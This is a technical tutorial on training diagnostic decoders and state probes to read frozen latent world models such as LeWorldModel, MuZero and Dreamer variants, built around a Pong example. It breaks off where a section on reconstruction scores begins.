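# Decoding future frames from a learned representation: how reconstruction probes work and what they can show

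## Why models that predict without pixels need a separate decoder

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to compare possible actions before taking one. Some world models predict the next camera image or game screen pixel by pixel. Others predict only a vector, a list of numbers that represents the next image. To find out what information the vector contains, researchers freeze the model and train a second network, a decoder, to turn its vectors back into images. They can then compare a decoded prediction with the image that actually followed.

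### Encoder, latent, predictor and rollout

Our example is a small game in the style of Pong. Its screen is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a ball of 2 by 2 pixels, two bats and a scoreboard. An agent moves the right bat up or down or leaves it where it is, and a fixed program moves the left bat. Whoever misses the ball loses a point. A frame is one picture of the screen.

The *encoder* is the part of the model that turns an observed frame into a vector, and that vector is the *latent*. (Some models use a grid of vectors. Many also let several past frames contribute, since a single still picture does not show which way the ball is moving.) The *predictor*, or dynamics model, computes the next latent from the current latent and an action. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the two parts as

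$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Their latent has 192 numbers. A colour frame of the Pong game has 64 × 64 × 3, or 12,288. That need not mean a loss, because a game this simple has so few moving parts that 192 numbers could describe a frame completely. Whether they do depends on what the training rewards.

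The encoder computes an *encoded latent* ($z$) from a frame the model has received. The predictor computes a *predicted latent* ($\hat{z}$) for a frame the model has not received. Feeding each predicted latent back into the predictor gives a *rollout*. Suppose the ball has just bounced off the left bat. The model encodes that frame once, and from then on the predictor works from its own output and a list of actions. Ten steps later, the predicted latent should represent the ball near the right bat, although the model has received no new frames. Errors accumulate during a rollout, so Maes and colleagues carry out only the first few actions of a plan before encoding a new frame and planning again.

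### Three families of decoder-free model

A decoder-free model is one whose own training never asks it to reproduce pixels.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, is trained to predict only three things at each step of a rollout: the reward, the value (the total reward it can expect from there on) and the policy (the move its search would choose). *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) gives two reasons for leaving pixels out. Planning in pixels takes too much computation in large problems, and a model that must reconstruct the screen spends most of its capacity on detail that may not matter. MuZero's loss doesn't require the latent to hold enough information to rebuild the frame. In Pong, such a model has to track the ball, which decides the next point, but it could drop the score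 digits, which don't affect how the ball moves. Training without pixels also gives the model less to learn from. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) points out that the reward is a single number and often a rare one. The paper introduces EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero with an added consistency loss, which pulls each predicted latent towards the encoded latent of the frame that followed.

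Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn their behaviour inside rollouts, and in the standard version a pixel loss shapes the latent. Several groups have removed that loss and kept the rest. They object that large, irrelevant areas of the image dominate the loss, as Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer*. The Pong ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, so a model could omit it with little increase in the loss. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, tested this by using driving videos as backgrounds for 20 simulated control tasks. The standard agent, DreamerV3, averaged 83.6 points, not far above the 47.9 of random actions, while their version without the pixel loss averaged 517.0. Instead of pixels, MuDreamer predicts the value and the action just taken. R2-Dreamer matches the latent to the encoder's features for the same frame. *Next Embedding Prediction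 Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which predicts the encoder's features for the next frame.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, compare prediction and outcome in the latent space itself. For LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with 15 million parameters, the prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the encoded latent:

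$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

*Delta-JEPA* (2026) argues that models can give up pixels because a planner needs information about how different actions lead to different futures, not photorealistic pictures of them. Without pixels to predict, the encoder can leave out details that the predictor could not forecast anyway, such as flicker in the background.

These families overlap. NE-Dreamer is a Dreamer agent with a JEPA-like loss, and EfficientZero is MuZero with a similar loss. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) places world models on a line from faithful reconstruction to value prediction only, with JEPAs nearer the first end and MuZero nearer the second. This ordering suggests that the Pong score would decode better from a JEPA than from MuZero, and training a decoder on each is one way to check that guess.

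### Collapse

A model trained to predict latents can *collapse*, meaning that its encoder gives different frames nearly the same latent, or latents that barely differ in some features. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every frame the same vector $c$ and the predictor always outputs $c$. The JEPA loss above is then exactly zero, even though a Pong frame with the ball on the left gets the same latent as one with the ball on the right, and a score of 0–0 gets the same latent as 9–3. A pixel loss prevents total collapse because one vector cannot reproduce two different frames, so a model trained without a pixel loss needs another way to prevent it.

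Maes and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which pushes the latents of a batch towards a round Gaussian cloud. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a bell curve. A constant latent projects to a single point and so fails the test everywhere. Morihira and colleagues and Bredis and colleagues use the Barlow Twins loss instead:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

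Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between feature $i$ of one vector and feature $j$ of the vector it should match. The first sum pushes each feature to correlate with its counterpart in the other vector, which a constant feature cannot do. The second sum penalizes different features for carrying the same information. Other decoder-free agents rely on data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, such as small shifts.

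Having to predict rewards may not stop a model's latent from collapsing to a constant, even though a constant latent predicts rewards badly. MuDreamer predicts reward, value and action, yet when Burchi and Timofte removed batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each feature by its spread across the batch), the spread of the encoder's features shrank to zero on some tasks. The average score on the ordinary version of the 20 tasks fell from 784.7 to 689.5. A low loss on predicting latents doesn't rule out collapse either, because a fully collapsed model achieves the lowest loss possible.

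### The diagnostic decoder and its neighbours

In a standard Dreamer, the pixel decoder's loss keeps the latents for different inputs distinct, and its output gives researchers images to inspect. The losses that replace the pixel loss also keep the latents distinct, but they don't produce images. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) describes the result in V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA video model that scores well on downstream tasks but has no built-in way to read its latents back out.

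A *diagnostic decoder* does only the second job. The researcher freezes the model, runs recorded frames through the encoder, and pairs each latent $z_t$ with its frame $o_t$. A new network $D$ then learns to make $D(z_t)$ close to $o_t$, usually by minimising the mean squared pixel difference. No gradient (the signal that tells a network how to change its weights) reaches the encoder or the predictor. Burchi and Timofte get the same separation while training the decoder alongside the agent, by using a stop-gradient operation that keeps the decoder's loss from affecting any other part.

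A decoder's pictures need a different interpretation if its loss also trains the model, even if the decoder itself looks identical. Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*, added a reconstruction function to MuZero and let the error flow back through the predictor and encoder to change the latents. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a loss of this kind made MuZero's model more faithful. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) aimed to interpret MuZero, but it also trained the decoder together with the model. The resulting program played board games slightly better than one without a decoder, and its results on Atari varied from game to game. Pictures from such a decoder show what MuZero's latents contain when it has been trained to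 reconstruct the screen, and the latents of an ordinary MuZero may contain less.

Another related tool is the *state probe*, a small network that estimates one named quantity from a latent. For the Pong game it might output the ball's two coordinates. Training it requires the ball's true coordinates for many frames, and someone has to choose that quantity in advance. A diagnostic decoder needs only the frames, and it can reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as that the latent has kept the game's score. But a probe gives a number with a clear meaning. On Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block across a table, Maes and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate the block's position and angle from the latent, and the estimates had correlations of 0.986 and 0.902 with the true values. With a small non-linear network the correlation for the angle rose to 0.990, so the latent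 did contain the angle, in a form that a linear probe could only partly recover.

### Where the method comes from

Both tools come from research on image classifiers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how far one can rebuild an image from its features, and they did it without a decoder. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until the features of the new image matched the target features $\Phi_0$:

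$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R$ penalises images that do not look natural. Reconstruction from the 1,000 numbers near the top of a classifier produced several visibly different pictures, all practically equivalent to the classifier.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to reconstruct images from another network's features in one pass. The diagnostic decoder developed directly from this method. With a squared-error loss, the network's best output is the average of all images that could have produced the given features. If a Pong latent has lost the ball's position, the ideal decoder therefore draws a faint smear everywhere the ball might be. Applied to the classifier AlexNet, their method recovered colours and rough object positions even from the top layers. Mahendran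 and Vedaldi's method produced sharper images from those layers but lost colour and position. Both methods used the same kind of features, so a detail missing from one reconstruction may still be in the features.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders of the same design, in which the encoder could adapt to the reconstruction task. These reconstructed images from the higher layers much better than decoders trained on the classifier's fixed features. Dosovitskiy and Brox took the gap as an estimate of how much image information the classifier's training had discarded. When they computed some features from greyscale images, the decoder still coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned those colours from photographs. A good picture may therefore partly reflect what the decoder has learned, which Liu calls the attribution problem.

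State probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure without interfering. A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Yet in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed. Probes therefore measure how easily a given kind of model can extract the information, as does a decoder of limited size.

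By 2026 decoders on frozen world models had become common. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses them to display a robot's plans, and *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) uses them to judge whether latents keep enough spatial detail. Some decoders are unsuitable for measuring what the features contain. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trains one that produces whole video from features of every fourth frame, so it has to generate the three frames in between without features for them. These frames make the video smoother, but their motion is not evidence about the features.

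### What a user wants to know

The most basic use of a decoder is to check whether the latent has collapsed. A completely collapsed latent is the same for every input, so the decoder produces the same average Pong screen each time. Maes and colleagues could rule this out for LeWorldModel because a decoder recovered the visible scene from a single latent of 192 numbers.

If the latent has not collapsed, the user will want to know which features survive in it, such as the ball, both bats or the score. The encoded latents are enough to answer this, but the answer can change from one moment to the next. Bredis and colleagues decoded frozen latents from agents in a maze. With Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, the object that mattered for the task could appear in one decoded frame and fade in later ones even though the scene had not changed, whereas with NE-Dreamer it stayed visible.

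The last question is whether the predictor keeps those features over several steps. Testing this requires a rollout with a decoded picture for each step. Burchi and Timofte gave MuDreamer 5 frames and decoded the next 59 predicted latents, which stayed close to the true sequence. LeWorldModel's rollouts for a robot arm and a cube preserved the layout of the scene but not the angle of the gripper. Some drift occurs because the timing of an event is hard to predict, not because the model is flawed. Ye and colleagues give the example of a Pong rally in which the right bat stands still, so the miss is easy to foresee, but the exact step at which the point is scored is very hard to predict.

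## Choosing the latent and the target frame, and training the decoder

A decoder learns from pairs of latents and frames, reconstructing each frame from its paired latent. A rollout has several of each, and how the researcher pairs them affects what a good reconstruction is evidence for.

### Four ways to pair latents with frames

In the earlier Pong rally, the ball is at the left bat at step 0 and near the right bat at step 10. The encoder turns the first frame, $o_0$, into the latent $z_0$, and a rollout from $z_0$ with ten actions ends in $\hat{z}_{10}$. The recording also contains the real frame at step 10, $o_{10}$, which the encoder can turn into $z_{10}$ afterwards.

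| Decoder's input | Target frame | What a good picture is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| $z_0$ | $o_0$ | The encoder kept the visible content of this frame |
| $z_{10}$ | $o_{10}$ | The encoder can represent the later frame, and the decoder can draw it |
| $\hat{z}_{10}$ | $o_{10}$ | The predictor carried the content correctly through ten steps |
| $z_0$ and the ten actions | $o_{10}$ | The starting latent and the actions determine the later frame |

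Decoding $z_0$ into its own frame tests the encoder, but a model with a good encoder can still predict badly. Maes and colleagues describe a possible case in Two-Room, a task in which a dot moves through a door between two rooms. LeWorldModel planned worse on this task than PLDM, an earlier JEPA, but a linear probe recovered the dot's position equally well from both models' latents, with a correlation of 0.996 for LeWorldModel. Maes and colleagues therefore suggest that LeWorldModel's weaker planning came from the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

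Decoding $z_{10}$ into $o_{10}$ is the same operation on a later frame, and it gives a reference for judging the prediction. If the ball is missing from the picture decoded from $z_{10}$, its absence from the picture decoded from $\hat{z}_{10}$ is no evidence against the predictor. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) measured this reference for models that predict video of a robot arm. Encoding and decoding the recorded frames gave a mean squared pixel error of 0.00019 to 0.00032, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Frames decoded from the models' predictions had errors of 0.011 to 0.034, so nearly all of the error came from the prediction. This reference is unusually good because the encoder and decoder were trained together. With a decoder-free model, the reference picture is often blurred even before any prediction is made.

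Decoding $\hat{z}_{10}$ into $o_{10}$ tests the encoder and the predictor together. The rollout has to use the recorded actions, because other actions lead to other frames. In the rollouts that Burchi and Timofte decoded, the agent's policy chose the actions from the predicted latents, so a difference from the real frames could also reflect a different action. Some predicted latents have no single correct frame. For example, the predictor in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* can compute a latent from an instruction such as "close the drawer" and a number for how much of the task should be done. The decoded pictures show a plausible path from the start to the goal, but other paths could also be correct. Even where a true frame exists, a bad picture is harder to interpret than a good one, because the predictor may have lost the information or only changed its format.

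The remaining option is to train a decoder to predict $o_{10}$ directly from $z_0$ and the actions. If $z_0$ contains the ball's position and speed, a large enough decoder can itself learn from thousands of rallies how the ball travels and bounces. It can then draw the ball in the right place at step 10 without the model's predictor ever running. Success is therefore little evidence about the predictor's quality, though it does show that $z_0$ contains what a good predictor would need.

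### What a predicted latent can contain

The predictor works from the same inputs as this direct decoder, and that limits what its output can contain. *Mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. For a deterministic predictor (one that always computes the same output from the same inputs), the *data-processing inequality* gives

$$I(\hat{z}_{t+k};\, o_{t+k}) \;\le\; I(z_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1};\, o_{t+k})$$

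In words, a predicted latent holds no more information about the future frame than the current latent and the actions together. The proof is short. Write $x$ for the current latent and the actions, drop the time indices, and split the information that $x$ and $\hat{z}$ jointly hold about $o$ in two ways:

$$I(x, \hat{z};\, o) = I(x;\, o) + I(\hat{z};\, o \mid x) = I(x;\, o)$$

$$I(x, \hat{z};\, o) = I(\hat{z};\, o) + I(x;\, o \mid \hat{z}) \;\ge\; I(\hat{z};\, o)$$

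The term $I(\hat{z}; o \mid x)$ is zero because $\hat{z}$ is computed from $x$, so it adds no information about $o$ once $x$ is known. The term $I(x; o \mid \hat{z})$ cannot be negative. The result also holds for a predictor that adds random noise, as Dreamer's does, as long as the noise is independent of the game.

Suppose the ball can reach the right side at eight equally likely heights. Specifying the height takes 3 bits. If the encoder has kept only whether the ball will arrive in the upper or lower half, and the actions reveal nothing more, then $z_0$ holds 1 bit about the height, and no predictor can recover the other 2. A perfect decoder trained with squared error would draw four faint balls, each at a quarter of full brightness.

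Once trained, the decoder is also a fixed function, so its picture cannot contain more information about this rally than the latent does. Anything else in the picture comes from what the decoder learned in training. It may draw the edges of the court and the usual colour of the bats without reading either from the latent. If nearly all training frames show a score of 0–0, it may draw that as well. A decoder that generates images by random sampling could even draw one sharp ball at one of the four possible heights, which would look like a confident prediction.

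The inequality covers everything the predictor receives, which is often more than one latent and some actions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains a version of its model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's actions change the scene. The predictor also receives the arm's measured pose, seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. If a decoded rollout shows the arm in the right place, this may be partly because the predictor was given the pose. Actions can also contain information about the scene. A skilled Pong player moves the bat to where the ball will arrive, so ten recorded actions indicate the ball's height even if $z_0$ contains no information about the ball. Recordings of a player that moves at random avoid this problem.

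The predictor cannot add information about the future frame, but it can make that information much easier to read. A decoder given $z_0$ has to work out ten steps of motion to place the ball, while one given a good $\hat{z}_{10}$ only has to read off a position. If the direct decoder draws the ball correctly and a decoder trained on $\hat{z}_{10}$, with enough data and capacity, cannot, then the predictor has probably dropped something that its inputs contained. If only the decoder trained on $\hat{z}_{10}$ succeeds, the inequality implies that the direct decoder had the information it needed but was too weak to do the predictor's calculation.

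### Keeping the decoder from changing the model

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the finished model, including the parts that behave differently during training. LeWorldModel's encoder ends in a layer with batch normalisation, and its predictor uses dropout, which sets a random 10% of its internal values to zero. In training mode, batch normalisation would make a frame's latent depend on the other frames in the batch, and dropout would make two rollouts from the same start differ.

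MuDreamer, from 2024, is an early example of the alternative, a stop-gradient. Burchi and Timofte added the decoder's loss to the model's total loss in the form

$$-\log p(o_t \mid \mathrm{sg}(s_t))$$

where $s_t$ is the latent and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. This arrangement lets researchers inspect pictures while the model is still learning. However, the latents keep changing while the decoder learns to read them, so some early errors belong to the decoder. Training it further after freezing the model removes that problem.

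Even with a stop-gradient, the decoder can affect the encoder and predictor indirectly. Many training programs limit the total size of the gradient across all networks, so a large decoder gradient shrinks the updates to the other two. Giving the decoder its own optimiser (the routine that updates the weights) prevents this.

Comparing several models requires training a new decoder of the same design for each, even if some already have one. Scardecchia and Yang did this in an artificial environment where each observation contained two numbers that the actions controlled and 100 numbers of fresh random noise. They trained some encoders to support reconstruction, some to make successive observations predictable from one another, and some to do both. For the encoders trained only for predictability, the built-in decoder had never been trained, so its output would have been meaningless. They therefore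 froze every encoder and trained a new decoder, predictor and probe on each. The encoders trained only for predictability gave very poor reconstructions, but probes recovered the two controllable numbers from them with about a hundredth of the error found with encoders trained only for reconstruction. Comparing reconstructions alone would therefore have ranked the more useful latents lower.

### How large the decoder should be

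If the decoder is too small, it misses information that the latent contains. If it is very large, it can memorise training frames, or recover information so faint in the latent that the model's own predictor could hardly use it. Since no size is right for every latent, it helps to train decoders of several sizes on the same latents and compare their errors on held-out frames.

V-JEPA 2 shows how hard it is to judge from a latent's size alone how well a frame can be decoded from it. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers in total, compared with 196,608 in the frame itself. Assran and colleagues trained a decoder on these latents with a squared-error loss. The decoded pictures showed the parts of the scene that matter for controlling the arm, but the background was blurred. They attribute part of the blur to the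 decoder's low capacity.

"Low" is relative here, because the decoder is a ViT-L, a standard size of image transformer with about 300 million parameters in the paper's list of encoders. The V-JEPA 2-AC predictor is about as large. The blur could also come from the averaging caused by a squared-error loss, or from V-JEPA 2's training, which allows the encoder to leave out unpredictable details. Training a larger decoder on the same latents would help separate these explanations. If the background became sharp on held-out videos, the latents must have contained the information, whereas continued blur would make the decoder's size a less likely explanation.

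### One frame, a clip or a past frame

V-JEPA 2's decoder draws each frame separately. Assran and colleagues chose this simple design, with no random sampling, because it made the decoder more useful for analysing rollouts. A decoder that reads a whole clip can fill in what is missing from one latent using its neighbours. If the ball is missing from $\hat{z}_5$ but present in $\hat{z}_4$ and $\hat{z}_6$, a clip decoder can draw it halfway between the two positions, so the video looks right at a step where the predictor failed.

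A single frame does not show motion, so a researcher who wants to know whether $z_t$ contains the ball's speed can train the decoder to produce both $o_{t-1}$ and $o_t$ from it. This would probably reveal little in LeWorldModel, because the encoder processes each frame alone and the predictor has to compare several latents to detect motion. When Maes and colleagues tried to estimate the speeds of a robot arm's joints from single latents, their better probe reached a correlation of only 0.386.

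MuDreamer's latent, by contrast, includes a running memory of earlier frames and actions, so its decoder could draw an object that has just moved out of view. A picture decoded from such a latent is better evidence about what the model has retained over time than about what the encoder extracted from the current frame.

Some decoders also receive a real past frame, which can make a latent seem to contain much more information than it does. Between successive Pong frames, the ball and bats may move by a pixel or two, while the court and usually the score stay the same. A decoder that receives $o_0$ along with the latent can copy nearly everything from $o_0$ and use the latent only to move the ball. The score can then appear in the decoded frame even if the latent doesn't contain it.

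Scardecchia and Yang built a decoder of this type because they wanted latents that are easy to predict but still produce detailed video, and a past frame can supply the details that do not change. They started from an existing image autoencoder and added layers through which the decoder receives the past frame, divided into 1,024 small patches. During training, the past frame was the one just before the target. In a rollout, the decoder uses the real starting frame at every step.

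The autoencoder's loss combined reconstruction with a term that rewards predictable latents. With an ordinary decoder, raising the weight of that term from 0 to 0.7 reduced the share of the latents' variation that a linear predictor could not explain from 0.21 to 0.07, but raised the reconstruction error by 54%. Giving the decoder the past frame as well lowered the error by 17 to 25% at every weight tested. Switching off the decoder's connection to the past frame then tested how much it depended on that frame. The error grew more when training had put a higher weight on predictability.

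This division of labour is an advantage for a generator of robot videos but a problem for a diagnostic decoder. A frozen encoder cannot respond by leaving out of the latent what the past frame already supplies, but the decoder still has little reason to learn to read the score from the latent when it can copy it from the past frame. A researcher who wants to know what the latent contains should therefore leave the past frame out. If the only available decoder uses one, only the parts of the picture that have changed since that frame are informative. For example, if the left player scores during a rollout, a correctly updated scoreboard cannot have been copied from the past frame.

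### Encoded latents, predicted latents or both

Most researchers train the decoder on encoded latents and then apply it unchanged to predicted ones. Assran and colleagues did this and showed three rows of images for one robot recording: the real frames, the frames decoded from encoded latents and the frames decoded from a rollout. The rollout started from a single frame and used the recorded actions. In its decoded frames, the arm moved correctly and the shelf and other untouched objects stayed the same, but by the last frame the cup was slightly too low. They attribute this to errors that accumulate over the rollout. The row decoded from encoded latents makes that explanation easier to check because it uses the same decoder without any prediction.

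They also ran the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once open. In the decoded pictures, the cup moved with the closed gripper but stayed in place when the gripper was open. The decoder received no actions, so the difference between the two sequences had to come from the predicted latents.

A decoder trained on predicted latents instead learns to map $\hat{z}_{t+k}$ to $o_{t+k}$. It can adapt to a format that only the predictor produces, so it often gives better pictures. But it can also hide the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor always places the cup slightly too low, this decoder will learn to draw the cup slightly higher than the latent indicates. The pictures will be right even though a planner that uses the latents directly will still get the wrong position. The decoder may also do part of the forecasting, as in the direct pairing.

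A single decoder trained on a mixture of encoded and predicted latents is convenient for display but less useful for measurement, because it may treat the two kinds of latent differently and correct only the predicted ones. Two separate decoders of the same design, one trained on each kind, are easier to interpret. The decoder trained on encoded latents tests whether the predictor's output can replace the encoder's, while the one trained on predicted latents estimates how much information the predictor's output still contains.

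### Splitting the data and deciding when to stop

A decoder's pictures count as evidence only for frames it did not train on, and splitting the frames at random is not enough. If frame 100 of a Pong game is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, the decoder has already trained on almost the same picture. It could use any distinctive feature of the latent to identify the moment and reproduce the picture it memorised. Assigning whole episodes (complete games or recordings) to either training or testing avoids this problem.

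Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, followed this rule when they trained decoders on LeWorldModel and on their own variant of it. For a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, they used 9,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for validation. Another dataset contained recorded demonstrations of human-designed tasks, plus extra episodes made by restarting a demonstration partway through and adding noise to its actions. Because each extra episode begins with a scene from the original demonstration, they kept every demonstration and its noisy continuations on the same side of the split. They used 47 demonstrations per task to train the decoder and 3 for validation.

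Their results also show why a random split would be especially misleading for some models. They gave each episode of the cube task its own background photograph and trained LeWorldModel on the new videos. The latents formed a tight cluster for each episode, even though the arm and the cube moved a great deal within it, so each latent mainly identified the background. Under a random split, a decoder could memorise the photograph for each cluster and reproduce it in the test frames. Splitting by episode makes the test backgrounds new, so the decoder can reproduce them only if the latent encodes their appearance.

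Even whole episodes can be near-copies. In a Pong game with a fixed opponent and no randomness, the same moves always produce the same frames. Removing duplicates, or using different random starting conditions for training and testing, keeps these copies from appearing in both sets. Ideally, the test episodes should also be ones the world model did not train on. Otherwise the encoder will have already trained on the frames used to test the decoder.

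Stopping decoder training too early makes a latent seem to hold less information than it does. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* shows reconstructions of one held-out frame per environment as a decoder trains, and they become steadily more accurate. The latents were frozen, so all of the improvement came from the decoder. The V-JEPA 2 decoder was trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 frames, or about 154 million frames counting repeats.

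A sensible rule is to stop training the decoder when the error on held-out episodes no longer falls. This can be too soon for an object as small as the Pong ball, because the total error may seem to have settled before the decoder has learned to draw the ball. Tracking the error around the ball separately shows whether training should continue.

Decoded pictures can also improve because the world model itself is improving. Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's latents at successive stages of training. The early pictures mostly showed slowly changing features, and later ones showed the full scene. Maes and colleagues attribute this change to the latents. A researcher can rule out improvement in the decoder as the cause by saving the model at several stages and training a new decoder to completion on the latents from each.

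Together, these choices lead to a short procedure. The version below trains on encoded latents and assumes, for simplicity, that the predictor needs only one past latent:

```
freeze encoder and predictor       # evaluation mode
split whole episodes into train, validation, test

repeat:
    o = random batch of frames from train
    z = encoder(o)                 # no gradient
    loss = mean((D(z) - o)^2)
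    update the weights of D only
    now and then: measure the loss on validation
until the validation loss stops falling
keep the D with the lowest validation loss

for each starting step t in test:
    z_hat = encoder(o[t])
    for k = 1 to K:
        z_hat = predictor(z_hat, a[t+k-1])    # recorded actions
        save the real frame      o[t+k]
        save the reference       D(encoder(o[t+k]))
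        save the prediction      D(z_hat)
```

### A complete example: LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel is a hard test of the method because a 224 by 224 RGB frame contains 784 times as many numbers as the model's 192-number latent. The decoder also has to recover all positions from a single vector, whereas the layout of a grid of vectors, like V-JEPA 2's, already indicates where things are.

Maes and colleagues built the decoder as a small transformer. It divides the output image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and assigns each patch a learned vector called a query. The queries collect information from the latent through several layers of cross-attention, a mechanism by which one set of vectors draws information from another. A final linear layer turns each query's result into the pixels of its patch. The queries are the same for every frame, so they can store what frames have in common, such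 as the colour of the table, but any difference between two decoded pictures must come from the latents.

In the paper's appendix, the decoder receives the vector from the encoder's last layer. The prediction loss, however, compares latents after another small network has transformed that vector, and the predictor's output matches the transformed version. A decoder meant for rollouts should therefore train on the transformed vector, or the predictions it decodes will be a different kind of input from the one it was trained on.

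For the rollouts, the model encoded three real frames and then predicted what followed without seeing any new ones. Each prediction step covered five actions. On Push-T, the decoded pictures closely matched the real motion of both the agent and the block. On the cube task, they matched the cube's movement but no longer showed the gripper's angle correctly at longer horizons.

The state probes help interpret these pictures. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and with DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder trained on about 124 million images. The table gives the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values, first for a linear probe and then for a small non-linear network.

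| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Block's position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |

With the non-linear probe, all three models score close to perfect, so all three latents contain the state of this simple scene. The linear probe separates the models more clearly, especially on the block's angle, which is hardest to read linearly from PLDM's latents. The high scores are consistent with the accurate Push-T pictures.

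On the cube task, the non-linear probe estimated the gripper's position from LeWorldModel's latents with a correlation of 0.998, but its rotation about the vertical axis with a correlation of only 0.213. With DINO-WM's latents, the correlation for rotation was 0.917, so the rotation is visible in the images and a probe can learn to estimate it. Maes and colleagues describe the orientation as fading at longer horizons and note that this fits the low probe scores. But the probes measure what the latents contain before any rollout begins, so much of the loss seems to occur in the encoder, and a better predictor could not restore it. Decoding the encoded latents of the same late frames would show how much the predictor adds to the loss.

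How much LeWorldModel's latents contain also depends on its training videos. When Chen and colleagues repeated the decoding on the cube task with a different background photograph in each episode, the decoded pictures kept the rough layout but blurred the gripper and the cube. The average error of the probes also rose, from 1.27 cm with the original background to 10.49 cm for the cube's position, and from 2.74 to 13.01 cm for the gripper's. Their variant of the model, which adds a loss that compares moments within the same episode, reduced these errors to 5.10 and 3.56 cm, and its decoded pictures showed both objects more clearly.

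## What a reconstruction score measures and what it misses

The mathematics of squared error explains why missing information shows up as blur when a decoder is trained with it, as with LeWorldModel's gripper and cube. It also explains how an object as small as the Pong ball can disappear without visible blur and with almost no effect on the error.

### Why lost information appears as blur

Take one latent $z$ and all the frames $o$ that could have produced it. The decoder outputs a single picture $d$ for all of them. Let $m = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]$ be the average of these frames, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing $d - o$ as $(d - m) + (m - o)$ and expanding the square gives

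$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert d - o \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = \lVert d - m \rVert^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(o_i \mid z)$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. The cross term vanishes because $m - o$ averages to zero. Only the first term depends on $d$, and it is zero when $d = m$. The best decoder therefore outputs the average of all frames compatible with the latent. The error that remains is the variance of each pixel given the latent, summed over all pixels.

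Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, explain that if two brightness values for a pixel are equally likely, the value halfway between them gives the lowest average squared error, even if no real frame contains it. In the earlier Pong example, the latent held only which half of the screen the ball would arrive in, so the best decoder drew four faint balls. Each of the 16 pixels they cover is white with probability 1/4 and therefore has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. These variances add up to 3, which is the lowest average squared error per frame that any decoder can achieve from this latent.

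A weak decoder can produce exactly the same picture from a latent that contains more information. Suppose the latent contains the ball's exact height, but in a form so complicated that a small decoder can extract only whether the ball is in the upper or lower half. The decoder's best output is again the average over four heights, with the same four faint balls and the same error of 3. In the equation, this error now belongs to the first term, but the researcher measures only the sum of the two. A decoder's error on held-out frames is therefore an upper limit on how much the latent leaves undetermined. A low error shows that the latent contains the information, but a high error could come from either the latent or the decoder.

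Blur also depends on the loss. With absolute instead of squared error, the best value for each pixel is the median. Each of the 16 pixels is black three times out of four, so the best picture is plain black, with no blur and no ball. *Comparing Correspondences* (2021) tested a loss that matches up the content of the two images before comparing them, and reports that, for an object at an uncertain position, this loss favours a sharp object in the centre of the possible positions. A sharp ball from a decoder trained with this loss would therefore not be evidence that the latent contained the ball's position.

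### Three common scores

The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the squared difference between decoded and true pixel values, averaged over all $N$ values in the frame:

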